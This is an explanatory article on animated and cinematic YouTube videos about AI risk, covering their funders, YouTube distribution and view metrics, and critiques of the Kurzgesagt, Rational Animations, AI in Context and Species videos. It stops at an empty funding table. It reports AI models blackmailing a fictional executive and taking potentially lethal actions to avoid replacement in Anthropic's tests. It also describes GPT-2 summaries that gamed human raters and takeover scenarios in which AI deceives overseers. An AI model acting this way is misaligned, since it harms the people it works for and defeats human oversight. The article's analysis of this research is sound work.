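# Animated and high-production videos about AI risk since 2022: funding, audience and effects

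## Who makes videos about AI risk, and how they reach viewers

Videos about AI risk are animated or cinematic films, mostly on YouTube, that explain to a general audience how advanced artificial intelligence could escape human control. A few science channels had touched on the subject earlier, but the genre took its present form after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Animators, presenters, scriptwriters and film crews now work on these videos, and philanthropic donors pay for much of the production.

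Most of these videos make the same short argument. AI companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at nearly all intellectual work. Engineers train such a system rather than writing its aims line by line, and nobody can yet reliably check what aims it has learned. If a system much more capable than its makers pursued aims they had not intended, it might deceive them, resist being switched off and take resources that people need, and by then people might be unable to stop it. Some videos conclude that everyone would die, while others keep to smaller claims, such as that the technology is improving fast or that existing systems sometimes behave strangely.

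The makers use several specialist terms. AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers and users intend. AI safety is the wider field of research, policy and advocacy aimed at preventing serious harm from AI, which in these videos mainly means loss of human control. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. No such system exists today, so the videos' central claim is a contested forecast. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, an April 2026 news report, says most AI experts in academia and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity, but it cites no survey.

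### Three kinds of maker

Kurzgesagt and SciShow are science channels that had large audiences long before they took up AI risk. Kurzgesagt is a Munich animation studio that Philipp Dettmer founded in 2013. Its English channel has 25.8 million subscribers and more than 350 videos, and it publishes in eight other languages. SciShow, an American science programme that Hank Green created in 2012, has roughly eight million subscribers. AI is a small part of what either channel makes. Much of their value to people who want to spread arguments about AI risk is that they reach viewers who came for other subjects, such as black holes or the immune system, many of whom would never look for a video about AI.

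A safety-funded studio is a producer whose main income is grants from donors concerned with AI risk. Rational Animations, the oldest of the well-known ones, makes drawn films about AI and about reasoning more generally. vidIQ's *Rational Animations YouTube Channel Stats* listed 351,000 subscribers and 46 videos in April 2025. The studio describes itself there as a remote team of about 40 people. Hand-made animation is slow, and OutlierKit, a commercial channel-analysis tool, estimates that the studio has recently released about one video every ten weeks, which is consistent with a catalogue of 46. OutlierKit found no short-form videos on the channel.

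AI in Context is a newer channel run by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers addressing what it considers the world's most pressing problems. Its presenter, Aric Floyd, tells documentary stories on built sets, filmed with cinema cameras. 80,000 Hours' *Our videos* lists three long films. The first dramatises AI 2027, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Another reconstructs the episode in which Elon Musk's chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler". The most recent, from early 2026, is about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. By the time it came out, the AI 2027 film had passed 10 million views and the Grok film 3 million. Those two films had brought the channel about 247,000 subscribers by December 2025.

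Independent creators choose what to publish on their own channels. Drew Spartz's Species, which had more than 300,000 subscribers in April 2026, is one of the largest channels that deal only with AI. It released one video every 28 days over a twelve-month period, with an average length of 18 minutes, according to Social Discovery's statistics page for the channel. The newest video listed there, from 9 May 2026, is "The First 48 Hours of an AI Civil War". The title fits a change Spartz described to an audience of creators that spring, from industry news to narrative films, including some about ways a superhuman AI might take over. Siliconversations, also independent, makes animated explainers about AI risk.

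A channel can be independently owned and still take money from groups concerned about AI risk. ControlAI, a British nonprofit that campaigns on the danger of superintelligence, pays for videos on other people's channels (called paid collaborations), including an episode of SciShow. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, had funded 30 media projects by April 2026. Kurzgesagt has taken a large grant from a funder of AI safety work, but says it earns most of its income from its viewers, through merchandise, crowdfunding and advertising. The same donors can therefore fund all three kinds of maker, but makers differ in how much they depend on them. If the donors left, Kurzgesagt would carry on, while Rational Animations would probably have to shrink or close.

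### From the first grants to the dispute over money

Donors were paying for these videos before November 2022, when ChatGPT was released and gave the subject a mass audience. Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025, first supported Rational Animations in November 2021, according to the grant text in Longterm Wiki's *Rational Animations — Video Animation Costs (2023)*. In March 2022 it made a grant to Kurzgesagt, which the studio said it was using for translation and TikTok videos.

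Open Philanthropy renewed its support for Rational Animations in May 2023 and again in February 2024. The stated purpose of these grants is narrower than one might expect. Good Ventures' *Rational Animations — Video Animation Costs (2024)* places the later one within the aim of growing the community of people who work on reducing global catastrophic risks. The funder was looking for recruits, in other words, and the description has nothing about changing what voters think. In summer 2024 Kurzgesagt put the argument in front of a far larger public with its own film on superintelligence, *A.I. – Humanity's Final Invention?*

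More groups began making or funding videos about AI risk in 2025. AI in Context launched in July with the AI 2027 film. In announcing the channel, Chana Messinger and Aric Floyd said they had opened with a story because a plain explainer on why AI might pose an existential risk would depend more on viewers already trusting its makers, and a new channel doesn't have that trust. The same year, ControlAI began paying for collaborations, and the Future of Life Institute opened a programme to fund makers of digital media.

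ControlAI reached far more viewers through other people's channels than through its own. The videos on the group's channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported, while one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million and the SciShow episode drew 1.8 million. Andrea Miotti, who founded the group, spoke of a "massive awareness gap with the public". Closing that gap is a different aim from finding researchers. The newspaper describes this turn to the public as a change of strategy for the whole movement, whose donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade on persuading elite institutions. The share of Americans who regularly get news on YouTube also rose, from 23% in 2020 to 35% in 2025, according to Pew Research Center (2026).

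In 2026, funding began to go to training creators, and people outside the movement began to argue about it. The Frame Fellowship took about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks and required that 60% of what they published in that time deal with AI's effects on society, including job losses as well as catastrophe. One fellow had reviewed books on TikTok, and several had been climate activists.

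On 5 September, the German physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, who has a large YouTube channel, published a video about an offer she had turned down. She said a lobbying group that would not name its funder had wanted to pay her to warn that AI would destroy humanity, and had already written the script. *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026) (roughly, "Who is manufacturing our AI anxiety"), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, retells her account and adds her view that money also pays for the opposite message. In November, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* supported that view by identifying more than 80 influencers on X who had probably taken money to promote articles friendly to the AI industry, some of which attacked "AI doomers". Model Republic belongs to the Midas Project, a watchdog critical of AI companies, so it is not a neutral source. Hossenfelder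 did not identify the lobbying group, so her account rests on her word.

### How YouTube distributes a video

YouTube assembles a different page for each visitor, and the success of most videos depends on whether its recommendation system puts them there. The system selects a few candidates from an enormous catalogue and ranks them by how likely the viewer is to click, keep watching and be satisfied. It predicts this from what the viewer has watched before and how similar people responded to the same video.

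Each appearance of a video's thumbnail, the small still picture that stands for it, is an impression. The click-through rate is the share of impressions that lead to a click. Average view duration is the mean time, or mean share of the video, that viewers then watch. Two multiplications connect them:

clicks = impressions × click-through rate

watch time = clicks × average view duration

If YouTube shows a thumbnail a million times and 5% of those impressions lead to a click, the video gets 50,000 plays, or 7,500 hours of viewing at nine minutes per play. A better thumbnail that raises the rate to 6% adds 10,000 plays with no change to the video. It can also lead to more impressions, because YouTube tends to show a video more often when it does well with its first viewers. But a misleading thumbnail can attract people who leave at once, which lowers the average view duration.

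Messinger (2025), in *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos*, gives an unusually full inside account of how a video reached viewers. Her team expected the AI 2027 film to get 15,000 to 50,000 views, but by December 2025 it had 8.9 million. 80,000 Hours advertised the film in a newsletter sent to 500,000 people, which helped at the start, but only about 4% of the film's traffic came from outside YouTube. The click-through rate rose over time, so the strangers to whom YouTube showed the film were more likely to click than the first wave, which included many newsletter readers.

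These figures do not reliably predict reach, though. The MechaHitler film had a higher click-through rate than its predecessor, its viewers watched a larger share of it (35% against 29%), and Hank Green posted urging his followers to see it. Yet it drew 2.7 million views, less than a third as many as the earlier film. Messinger suspects that people had less reason to pass it on to friends (outside traffic was 1.1%) and that a second film from a new channel is less of an event. She presents these as guesses, and two films are too few to confirm them. The share watched also depends on a film's length. Fewer people finish a long video than a short one, but a modest percentage of a long video can still mean more minutes watched than a high percentage of a short one.

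Makers have little control over the recommendation system, so they work on the title and thumbnail, which they control completely. YouTube lets a channel give one video several thumbnails at once, shows each to part of the audience and reports which did best. AI in Context uses this feature heavily, making dozens of thumbnails for every film, most of them after the film is public. The team launches with a few it likes and tests them against each other. If one does well, the next batch resembles it, and if none does, the designers try more varied pictures.

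A test takes about six hours to settle at the channel's rate of views, and the results can still shift meaningfully after three hours. YouTube refreshes the figures roughly every half hour. Someone on the team checks them almost continuously for the first few days, and the channel prefers to launch on a Wednesday so that the team has working days left to do this. The team usually avoids changing the title and the thumbnail together, because it could not tell which had made the difference. It drops an obviously failing thumbnail before the result is statistically significant. When views are low and a test is inconclusive, it sometimes stops testing for a while and leaves the best thumbnail in place.

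The team has found few general rules for thumbnails. Large text works, graphs do surprisingly well, and the presenter's face helps on some films but makes no difference on others. For at least two of the first three films, and perhaps all three, the winning thumbnail did not yet exist on launch day. The team once tried to pick winners in advance by running paid advertisements, but the results did not match how the thumbnails performed after release.

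A title can matter as much. Spartz told creators at the Frame Fellowship's event that one of his videos had flopped at first. It was about an experiment in which a chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. He said he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found deep in the company's paper, and the video went on to get 10 million views. This is his recollection of one video, and something else may have caused the rise in views. But it shows why makers who can see within hours how each wording affects views will tend to drift towards the most alarming wording that the material allows.

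Makers also ask for likes and comments. Messinger and Floyd asked readers of their announcement to like the film and leave a comment, even a short one, so that more people would see it. Some of the early likes and positive comments on such a video therefore come from people who agreed with its message before watching.

### What a view count measures

YouTube changed how it counts views on 24 August 2026. Before then, a long video had to hold a viewer for some minimum time before YouTube counted a view. The company never clearly published the threshold, but Pixel Envy's *YouTube Will Mimic the Dishonest View Counts of Other Social Video Platforms* notes that many people used thirty seconds as a rule of thumb. A view now counts from the first frame, even if the video starts playing by itself as someone scrolls down the Home page. YouTube (2026) now calls the old measure an "engaged view", meaning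 that the person clicked to watch or stayed past the first seconds, and still uses it to decide what creators may earn. NewscastStudio's *YouTube changes how views are counted across all video formats* (2026) reported that the company told creators to expect their public counts to climb faster.

This change makes it harder to compare the popularity of videos about AI risk. The AI 2027 film's 8.9 million views as of December 2025 were all counted under the old, stricter rule. Its total in December 2026 will combine views counted under both rules, and a film released this autumn will look more popular than an equally popular one from the autumn before. The rule for short vertical videos changed earlier. Every start and replay has counted as a view since 31 March 2025, according to Digiday's *YouTube Shorts view count update wins over brands*.

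Even if the definition of a view were stable, view counts would not show how many people watched. Someone who starts a video on a phone and finishes it on a television can count twice. In a post about the MechaHitler film, Hank Green asked his followers to watch it and then "watch it a second time" so that YouTube would show it to more people. Anyone who saw both of AI in Context's first two films is counted in both totals, so the films' 13 million views do not represent 13 million different people. Some plays of a video as a paid advertisement also count toward its public total, according to YouTube's *How engagement metrics are counted*.

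Other errors make view counts too low. A family or school class watching on one screen has usually counted as a single view. Press Publish's *YouTube Changed What Counts as Views (Again)* (2026), a newsletter issue of 18 November, reports a further change that concerns this kind of group viewing. Ad blockers can also keep plays from being counted at all. Geerling, in *Digging deeper into YouTube's view count discrepancy*, reports that views on technology channels fell sharply in 2025 while his own advertising income stayed flat, and he is almost certain that ad blockers are the reason. Viewers of videos about AI may well resemble his. Outsiders have no good way to work out how far the overcounts and undercounts cancel out.

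Watch time is more informative than view counts, but it doesn't show how many viewers finished a video. The AI 2027 film's 1.4 million hours of watch time over 8.9 million views average a little over nine minutes per view, or 29% of the film. That average would result if every viewer left about three tenths of the way in, before the ending and any request the film makes of its audience, or if 2.6 million plays ran to the end and the rest stopped immediately. The actual pattern is somewhere between these extremes, and only the channel can see the minute-by-minute retention data that would show it.

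Minutes watched don't show whether a film changed anyone's mind, and the way YouTube chooses an audience makes this harder to tell. YouTube recommends a film to people who are likely to watch it to the end. For a film about AI catastrophe, many of them will already worry about AI or enjoy stories about disaster, and those who already worry have less room to change their views. View counts also include people who disagree with the film. Some commenters on the AI 2027 film called it one of the best videos they had seen in years, while others called it fear-mongering or said that language models are mere prediction tools. Messinger writes that her team tracks views and watch hours but has no good data on who is watching, or on whether watching changes what they do.

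## How the best-known videos explain AI risk

The best-known videos all conclude that people could lose control of advanced AI, but they start from different places. Kurzgesagt starts from the evolution of brains, Rational Animations from a thought experiment and a programming error, AI in Context from two fictional futures, and Species from a laboratory test of chatbots. Each video presents only part of the argument, and some distort the evidence.

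### From flatworms to superintelligence

Kurzgesagt's *A.I. – Humanity's Final Invention?* (2024) is a history of intelligence in just under fifteen minutes, followed by an advertisement. The narrator defines intelligence as the ability to learn, reason and acquire skills, and to use them to solve problems. Brains consume a lot of energy, so most animals evolved only as much intelligence as a narrow range of tasks required. Human ancestors evolved general intelligence, which they could apply to almost any problem. They also passed on what they learned, so each generation built on the knowledge of the last, and humans came to dominate the planet.

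The narrator says computers are on the same path. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 was something like a bee, excellent at one task but useless at others. ChatGPT is far broader, though the narrator still classes it as narrow. The step comparable to the emergence of human intelligence would be artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can learn any mental task a person can.

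The narrator then asks viewers to imagine a million copies of an AGI working around the clock at ten times human speed, in a world with 8 million scientists. He doesn't calculate how much work the copies would do, but if a scientist works 40 of the week's 168 hours, one copy does the work of 10 × 168/40 = 42 scientists. A million copies do the work of 42 million, about five times the scientific workforce. Some of that labour could go into AI research. Better AI would then do better AI research, and this loop might produce a superintelligence that would see humans as we see squirrels. The narrator says this could take months, years or decades, and calls it speculative.

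The drawings of animals climbing a ladder of intelligence give the video much of its force, because they make human control of the planet look recent and reversible. The account of the technology is less precise. After warning that he is "massively oversimplifying", the narrator says machine learning lets algorithms write their own code. Engineers actually write the code, and training adjusts the enormous set of numbers, called weights, that the code uses. The difference matters for the later argument because people can read code but cannot yet reliably read a system's aims from its weights. The narrator also says that anyone with enough storage could copy an AGI endlessly. But running the copies would take processors and electricity. A shortage of either could slow the loop, as could the need to test new ideas in large, slow experiments.

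He adds that most AI researchers expect AGI this century, but their answers depend on the wording of the question. In AI Impacts' late 2023 survey of researchers, the median answers ranged from the late 2040s to well into the 2110s. His description of existing systems is more outdated. He says ChatGPT doesn't understand what it writes and can help with "some maths problems", so a new viewer would underestimate what AI systems could do by late 2026.

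The video never explains why a superintelligence would do harm, which is its largest gap. The narrator observes that humans have not been kind to animals they consider less intelligent, then says nobody knows what a superintelligence would want. The comparison shows that a more intelligent species can push others aside, but it gives no reason to expect that a machine trained by engineers would share the motives of an evolved animal. The word "alignment" never comes up, and the concrete dangers the narrator lists, such as a designer virus or an addictive social network, come from people giving bad orders to an obedient AI.

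### Why a wish leaves out most of what people want

Rational Animations' *The hidden complexity of wishes* (2023) adapts Yudkowsky's 2007 essay of the same name, with small changes that he approved. The story concerns an imaginary device, the Outcome Pump, which resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. The owner's elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The pump takes no instructions in English, so the owner holds up her photograph and sets the pump to favour futures in which she is far from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air, far from the centre, as the setting required.

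The pump's arithmetic explains why it does this. The owner can give each outcome its own probability of a reset. If heads triggers a reset 99% of the time and tails 1% of the time, heads survives one time in a hundred and tails 99 times in a hundred, so a fair coin lands tails with odds of 99 to 1. More generally:

final chance of an outcome ∝ its ordinary chance × (1 − its reset probability)

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a rescue by firefighters ordinarily has a 1 in 100 chance and a gas explosion 1 in 10,000. If the explosion carries the mother so much farther that its survival factor is a thousand times larger, it becomes ten times as likely as the rescue. This can happen without malice because the pump searches every possible future, including ones the owner would never have thought to rule out.

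Adding conditions to the wish does not help much. If the owner forbids explosions, the mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Each condition rules out one bad future and leaves the others. The owner also wants her alive, uninjured and not terrified, would sacrifice the family dog if necessary but would rather not, and could keep listing preferences indefinitely. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it contains the whole of human morality.

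An animated mother flying through the air conveys this faster than the term "objective function", engineers' name for the quantity a system maximises. Unlike the pump, which has no concept of a mother, a modern chatbot was trained on a vast amount of text about mothers and fires, and would not suggest blowing up the building. In a May 2024 note, Yudkowsky rejected some readers' view that the essay was a failed prediction that machines would never understand human values. He wrote that his point concerned how much an AI's goals would have to include, and that he had never denied that a superintelligence could predict or understand human values.

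His critics argue that if a model can judge outcomes roughly as people do, engineers can train another system on its judgements, so nobody has to write the wish out by hand. This is a better objection than the one he answers, and such training does make stating the goal easier. Defenders of the essay reply that a perfect judge would still leave the harder task of getting a powerful system to care about the verdicts, even when it could fool the judge instead. The video doesn't mention this exchange, most of which took place after its release. The video's summary, that humanity has no idea how to make AIs follow complex goals that track human values, is too strong for today's assistants, which mostly do follow such goals. It may still hold for systems that people can no longer check.

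### How two reversed signs changed GPT-2's training

In January 2024 Rational Animations covered a real incident. While OpenAI was training GPT-2, an early language model, from human feedback, a programming error made the model produce nothing but sexually explicit text. The script follows a short passage in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). Writer, the pseudonymous studio member who posted the script, credits most of it to a scriptwriter called Jai.

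OpenAI's method, now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, trained one model with the help of two others, and the video gives each a character. The Apprentice is the copy of GPT-2 in training. The Values Coach is a reward model, which learns to predict what human raters like. In the paper, a rater saw four continuations of a passage and picked the best. If the reward model gives continuation *i* the score *rᵢ*, it predicts that the rater will pick number *b* with probability

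exp(*r_b*) / (exp(*r*₀) + exp(*r*₁) + exp(*r*₂) + exp(*r*₃))

and training adjusts the scores until the picks that raters really made become likely.

The Apprentice could then chase high scores, but it would soon find strings of cheerful nonsense that fool the reward model. OpenAI therefore kept an untouched copy of GPT-2, the video's Coherence Coach, and penalised the Apprentice for drifting away from it. The full reward for a continuation was

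*R* = *r* − β*K*

where *K* is the logarithm of how many times likelier the Apprentice is to write that continuation than the original GPT-2, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Natural text has a small *K* and gibberish a very large one.

A programmer who reverses the sign of *R* by accident usually gets gibberish, because the model now earns reward for drifting. OpenAI's bug also reversed the penalty. The two reversals cancelled for *K* and left only *r* upside down. Invented scores, with β at 0.1, show the difference:

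| Continuation | *r* | *K* | Intended: *r* − 0.1*K* | Whole reward reversed: −*r* + 0.1*K* | Penalty reversed as well: −*r* − 0.1*K* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant and natural | 1 | 1 | **0.9** | −0.9 | −1.1 |
| Sexually explicit and natural | −3 | 2 | −3.2 | 3.2 | **2.8** |
| Gibberish made of pleasing words | 2 | 60 | −4.0 | **4.0** | −8.0 |

The bold figure in each column marks what the model learns to write. OpenAI had told its raters to score explicit text very low, so fluent explicit text became the best answer to every prompt, even innocent ones. The researchers were asleep during the run and found out after it had finished.

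This video explains training better than the others. A viewer learns what each component does and why removing one would break the system, and the jokes about coaches correspond to real terms in an equation. OpenAI never published the faulty line of code, so the deleted minus sign is a plausible guess, the only one in the video, and the narrator is open about it.

The video's framing is less careful. According to its description, reproduced in Lifeboat Foundation's *The True Story of How GPT-2 Became Maximally Lewd* (2024), OpenAI was trying to make GPT-2 "as helpful and ethical as possible". Ziegler and colleagues had much narrower goals in their paper. They wanted GPT-2 to continue text in a positive or vividly descriptive style and to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. The bug occurred in the positive-style task. The narrator also presents the human raters as a safeguard that failed,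 but leaves out the remedy the researchers proposed, a mechanism like the cord that lets any worker on a Toyota assembly line halt production. OpenAI's raters could see what the model was writing but had no such way to stop the training.

A typing error is also a weak example of the problem in the wishes video, since anyone who notices it can easily fix it. The same paper contains a better example. Raters preferred the trained model's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time, apparently because the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source and raters could check copying quickly. There was no sign error to fix, but the model still learned to produce what raters found easy to approve instead of what the researchers meant by a good summary.

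### AI 2027, a forecast told as a story

AI in Context's first film, Floyd (2025), in *We're not ready for superintelligence*, moves from a toy model to the fate of the world. Floyd narrates AI 2027, the scenario in which the AI Futures Project imagined the next few years month by month. Its causal chain is roughly this:

1. AI companies release agents, programs that carry out long tasks on a computer, and some people lose their jobs to them.
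2. The leading American company, which the scenario calls OpenBrain, puts its best agents to work on AI research. Each generation speeds up the building of the next.
3. The US and Chinese governments come to see the systems as strategic assets. China steals a model, the Americans tighten security, and each side fears what the other will do if it slows down.
4. The systems become too fast and too capable for people to supervise, and one of them develops aims its makers did not intend.
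5. Researchers find evidence of this, and a small group of people must choose whether to slow down or race ahead.
6. If they race, the AI eventually kills everyone. If they slow down, humans keep control, but a handful of them hold more power than anyone ever has.

The acceleration leaves people little time to understand what they have built, and the rivalry means that anyone who stops to look risks falling behind. Kurzgesagt's video includes the acceleration but not the rivalry, so the film adds an explanation of why anyone would carry on after seeing warning signs. It also attaches dates and decision-makers to the risk. 80,000 Hours' *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means* recommends the scenario because of its authors' records, citing lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's prescient predictions in 2021 and Eli Lifland's standing among the world's top forecasters. The post also mentions dozens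 of war games, and says the scenario deserves attention even from people who don't accept all its claims.

Critics object that viewers cannot tell how much of this is judgement. The scenario's five research appendices and simulation code make it look like the output of a model. One commenter on Messinger's retrospective argued that the modelling choices made by the scenario's authors largely determine the headline dates, whatever data goes in. Much of the rest comes from extending a graph by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, that plots the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long a human would need. The commenter cited several critics who think the graph cannot support that extrapolation. The scenario's authors considered 2027 a plausible date for the events they described, but not the median date, which is a much weaker claim than the title suggests.

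The same commenter thought the film implied that most experts agree with it, and pointed to a 2025 survey in which 76% of AI researchers doubted that existing approaches would scale up to AGI. He wanted such caveats near the front. Viewers watch an average of nine minutes of the roughly 40-minute film, so early caveats would reach more of them.

Matt Reardon's complaint is different. Messinger summarises his critique as being mostly that the film makes no argument. A story shows one event following another, and the viewer may accept the sequence without ever asking which step is doubtful. Suppose someone gives each of the six steps an 80% chance, given the ones before it. The whole chain then has a probability of about 26%, yet on screen it feels like the natural course of events. (A low figure for one chain would not make the overall risk low, because there are other routes to the same end.)

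The channel's reason for opening with a story was that a plain argument needs more trust. One reader of its announcement objected that specific predictions need even more, since an argument at least shows its assumptions. The makers have answered some of these criticisms. 80,000 Hours points out that the film includes criticisms and counterarguments, as well as an interview with Kokotajlo. Messinger lists "too speculative" among viewers' complaints but does not answer it. The channel more or less conceded Reardon's point when it announced its third film, saying that the first two had been circling the central message and that it now wanted to go through the whole argument at least once.

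The forecast has changed since the film's release. In November 2025, Kokotajlo said that events were running somewhat slower than the scenario and put his own estimate for AGI at around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. This makes the film's title less reliable as a prediction.

Some objections have held up less well than the forecast. Many commenters called language models mere prediction tools that could never do serious intellectual work, which is hard to maintain now that such systems settle old mathematical problems. *Superintelligence?*, a critique on a University of Texas website, named two barriers, models' limited context and a plateau in computing power, but neither has stopped progress. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies, as the scenario's early steps require. The companies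 disagree about how much this speeds up their research, so the feedback loop remains an open question. Nothing yet confirms the scenario's later steps, in which a system with hidden aims outmanoeuvres its makers. The complaint about hidden judgement holds whether or not the forecast's dates prove right.

### The whole argument, with a villain called Sable

The third AI in Context film, from early 2026, takes its argument from Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They argue that engineers make AI by adjusting billions of numbers until the system's outputs score well, without knowing what they have made. Many different sets of aims would earn the same scores in training, so high scores don't show that the system has the intended aims. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but produced a species that invented contraception and artificial sweeteners.

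The next step in the argument is that almost any aim, including an unintended one, is easier to achieve with more resources and harder to achieve after being switched off or retrained. A capable system that understood this would have a reason to behave well until it no longer needed to. If it were far more capable than humanity, it would win a conflict, and nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. Engineers would therefore have to succeed at the first attempt on a superintelligence, using methods they could test only on weaker systems. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that nobody should build a superintelligence.

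The earlier videos lack this explanation. The Outcome Pump harms its owner because the owner stated the wrong goal. In the book, the makers might state the right goal and still get a system that pursues something else. Researchers call the first problem outer alignment and the second inner alignment, and solving one does not solve the other.

The film presents the argument through the book's central story, about an AI called Sable. 80,000 Hours says Floyd interviewed Soares for five hours. It says the film also includes people with a range of views about the book: Bill Foster, a sitting member of the US Congress; Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Donald Trump; and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The makers say they don't agree with all of the book and use the film to explain where they differ. This is an improvement on the AI 2027 film because viewers see informed people disagree about the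 premises.

Most of the disagreement is about two premises. The first is that training selects aims almost at random from those that score well. A critic can reply that today's models learn from human writing and judgements, so their aims might end up close to human ones, as their mostly decent behaviour suggests. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a system with other aims would also behave decently while people were still in charge. The second premise is that there is only one attempt. If capability rises gradually, engineers get many attempts on systems that can do limited damage, and may learn enough from those failures. Perhaps the central dispute in the field is whether such lessons would still apply to a system that can defeat its overseers.

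Viewers who discussed the film were impressed by its production but found holes in the plot. One could not work out how Sable stopped rival AIs, why the virus it released stopped at 10%, or why the final extinction happened as it did. These gaps are partly excusable, because people may be unable to predict a superintelligence's methods, just as a weak chess player can be sure of losing to a champion without knowing which moves will do it. But the viewer complained that if this was the point, the film should have said so. The story is meant to make a takeover seem possible, and a sceptic who finds a gap in it will reasonably suspect a gap in the argument. Another viewer thought the film might be too technical for a general audience and asked whether the team had tested it on one.

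### The blackmail experiment, and the word "murder"

Species' most successful video offers evidence rather than the stories and reasoning found in the others. In June 2025 Anthropic published tests of 16 leading language models, including its own and some from OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. According to the Institute for Law & AI, researchers told each model that a company had acquired it to work as an autonomous email agent. They gave it a harmless goal, such as promoting American manufacturing, along with the company's email archive and tools for sending messages and running commands. The company, its staff and its emails were all fictional. The researchers then designed the scenario so that the model could fulfil its goal, or avoid being replaced, only through misconduct, which in the best-known version meant blackmailing an executive.

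The models often chose blackmail, at rates of up to 96% (Nolan 2025, *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*). In other versions of the tests, models leaked confidential defence blueprints, and VentureBeat reports that in the most extreme scenarios they took actions that could have led to a person's death.

The 96% rate comes from repeated runs of a scenario that researchers built to provoke blackmail, so it does not estimate how often an office assistant will blackmail anyone. The researchers acknowledged this. FOX 29's *AI willing to let humans die, blackmail to avoid shutdown, report finds* quotes them as saying that the models took potentially harmful actions when "we closed off ethical options". Anthropic also published its methods so that others could try to replicate and challenge the results.

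The experiment still supports a limited conclusion. The researchers had not asked for blackmail, and the goals were innocuous. Models from competing companies behaved alike, so the fault was not peculiar to one firm's training. People who worry about AI risk see an early case of a system resisting shutdown because shutdown would interfere with its task, as the book's argument predicts. Sceptics answer that language models continue the text they are given, and that these models were continuing a familiar thriller plot in which a threatened machine holds a compromising secret. The test cannot fully separate the two explanations, although the difference would matter less to a company whose own emails resembled the scenario.

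Spartz's narration opens with claims that go well beyond this evidence. In the transcript at Playing in the World Game's *AI's go rogue in the service of self-preservation* (2025), he says that the researchers "didn't even hint at" blackmail, and then that an AI "literally tried to murder a company employee". The first claim is defensible if it means that the instructions did not mention blackmail, but it omits that the researchers worked to leave the model no good alternative. The second is wrong as stated, because the employee was fictional and nobody was in danger. "In a simulation, models chose actions that would have let a person die" would have been accurate and still alarming. Spartz does later ask, though, whether the result might have been an isolated case.

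The video is better documented than its opening suggests. Its source list gives a timestamp for each claim and cites the pages of Anthropic's appendix that contain the exact prompts. Few YouTube videos are so easy to check, and a viewer who followed the link would find the context that the narration leaves out.

The list also supports part of Spartz's account of reaching 10 million views by changing "blackmail" in the title to "murder". Its heading, *Sources for No, Seriously, an AI Blackmailed a Researcher To Avoid Shutdown*, shows that there was a title about blackmail. The list already includes the line about murder, at sixteen seconds, so he apparently changed the title but not the video. Neither title is accurate. The first makes a researcher the victim, when the target was a character in the researchers' own fiction. The second, which drew the audience, promotes the most extreme scenario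 over the main result.

### What a viewer learns about alignment

Someone who watched all of these videos would learn that people can fail to state what they want, that a system can learn something other than what they stated, and that good behaviour in training does not prove which aims a system has. They would understand why competition makes it hard to stop AI development and why automating AI research could shorten the time available. They could also explain how at least one real training method went wrong.

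Viewers might be confused about how well a dangerous AI understands human values. The Outcome Pump kills because it has no understanding of them. The chatbots in Anthropic's test understood them well enough to predict that an executive would make concessions to keep a secret. These failures have different remedies, and no video in the group compares them. Viewers could also think the evidence is all of one kind, when it includes a real bug, a staged experiment, a forecast and a parable.

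The videos teach almost none of what a person starting technical work on AI safety needs from day to day. They barely touch on how researchers distinguish a model's stable aims from role-play, look for aims inside a network's weights, or show that a new safety method works better than an old one. They don't teach programming or the mathematics of training, and they say little about which open problems are small enough for a newcomer to attempt.

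The GPT-2 video comes closest to helping viewers get started in AI safety. Its description, as reproduced by Lifeboat Foundation, links to OpenAI's paper, a tutorial on learning from human feedback and a lecture series called "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Ziegler and colleagues released some of the human ratings with their paper, along with code for a version of GPT-2 that has 124 million parameters, which is small by current standards. A beginner with some programming experience could reverse the two signs and reproduce the mistake.

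## Who paid for the videos, how much and on what terms

Open Philanthropy has given animators more than any other donor whose payments are public, but most of that money was for subjects other than AI. Since late 2021 it has committed about $12.7 million to Kurzgesagt, Rational Animations and another animation producer, Should We Studio. Roughly $9.9 million of this was for videos about humanity's long-term future or about effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their time and money. Only the $2.8 million for Rational Animations was mainly for videos about AI. Open Philanthropy is the philanthropy of Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder whom The Philadelphia Inquirer counts among the AI safety movement's most influential donors.

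### The documented sums

The table below covers funding for videos and other media mainly about AI. Open Philanthropy published its own awards. Abramovitch collected the figures for the FTX Future Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund in 2025, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* The FTX Future Fund was the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in November 2022, and the Long-Term Future Fund makes smaller grants for work on existential risk. The prize amounts come from *Announcing Superintelligence Imagined*, the notice for a Future of Life Institute contest that accepted entries in almost any medium.

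| Date | Funder | Recipient | Amount | Stated purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
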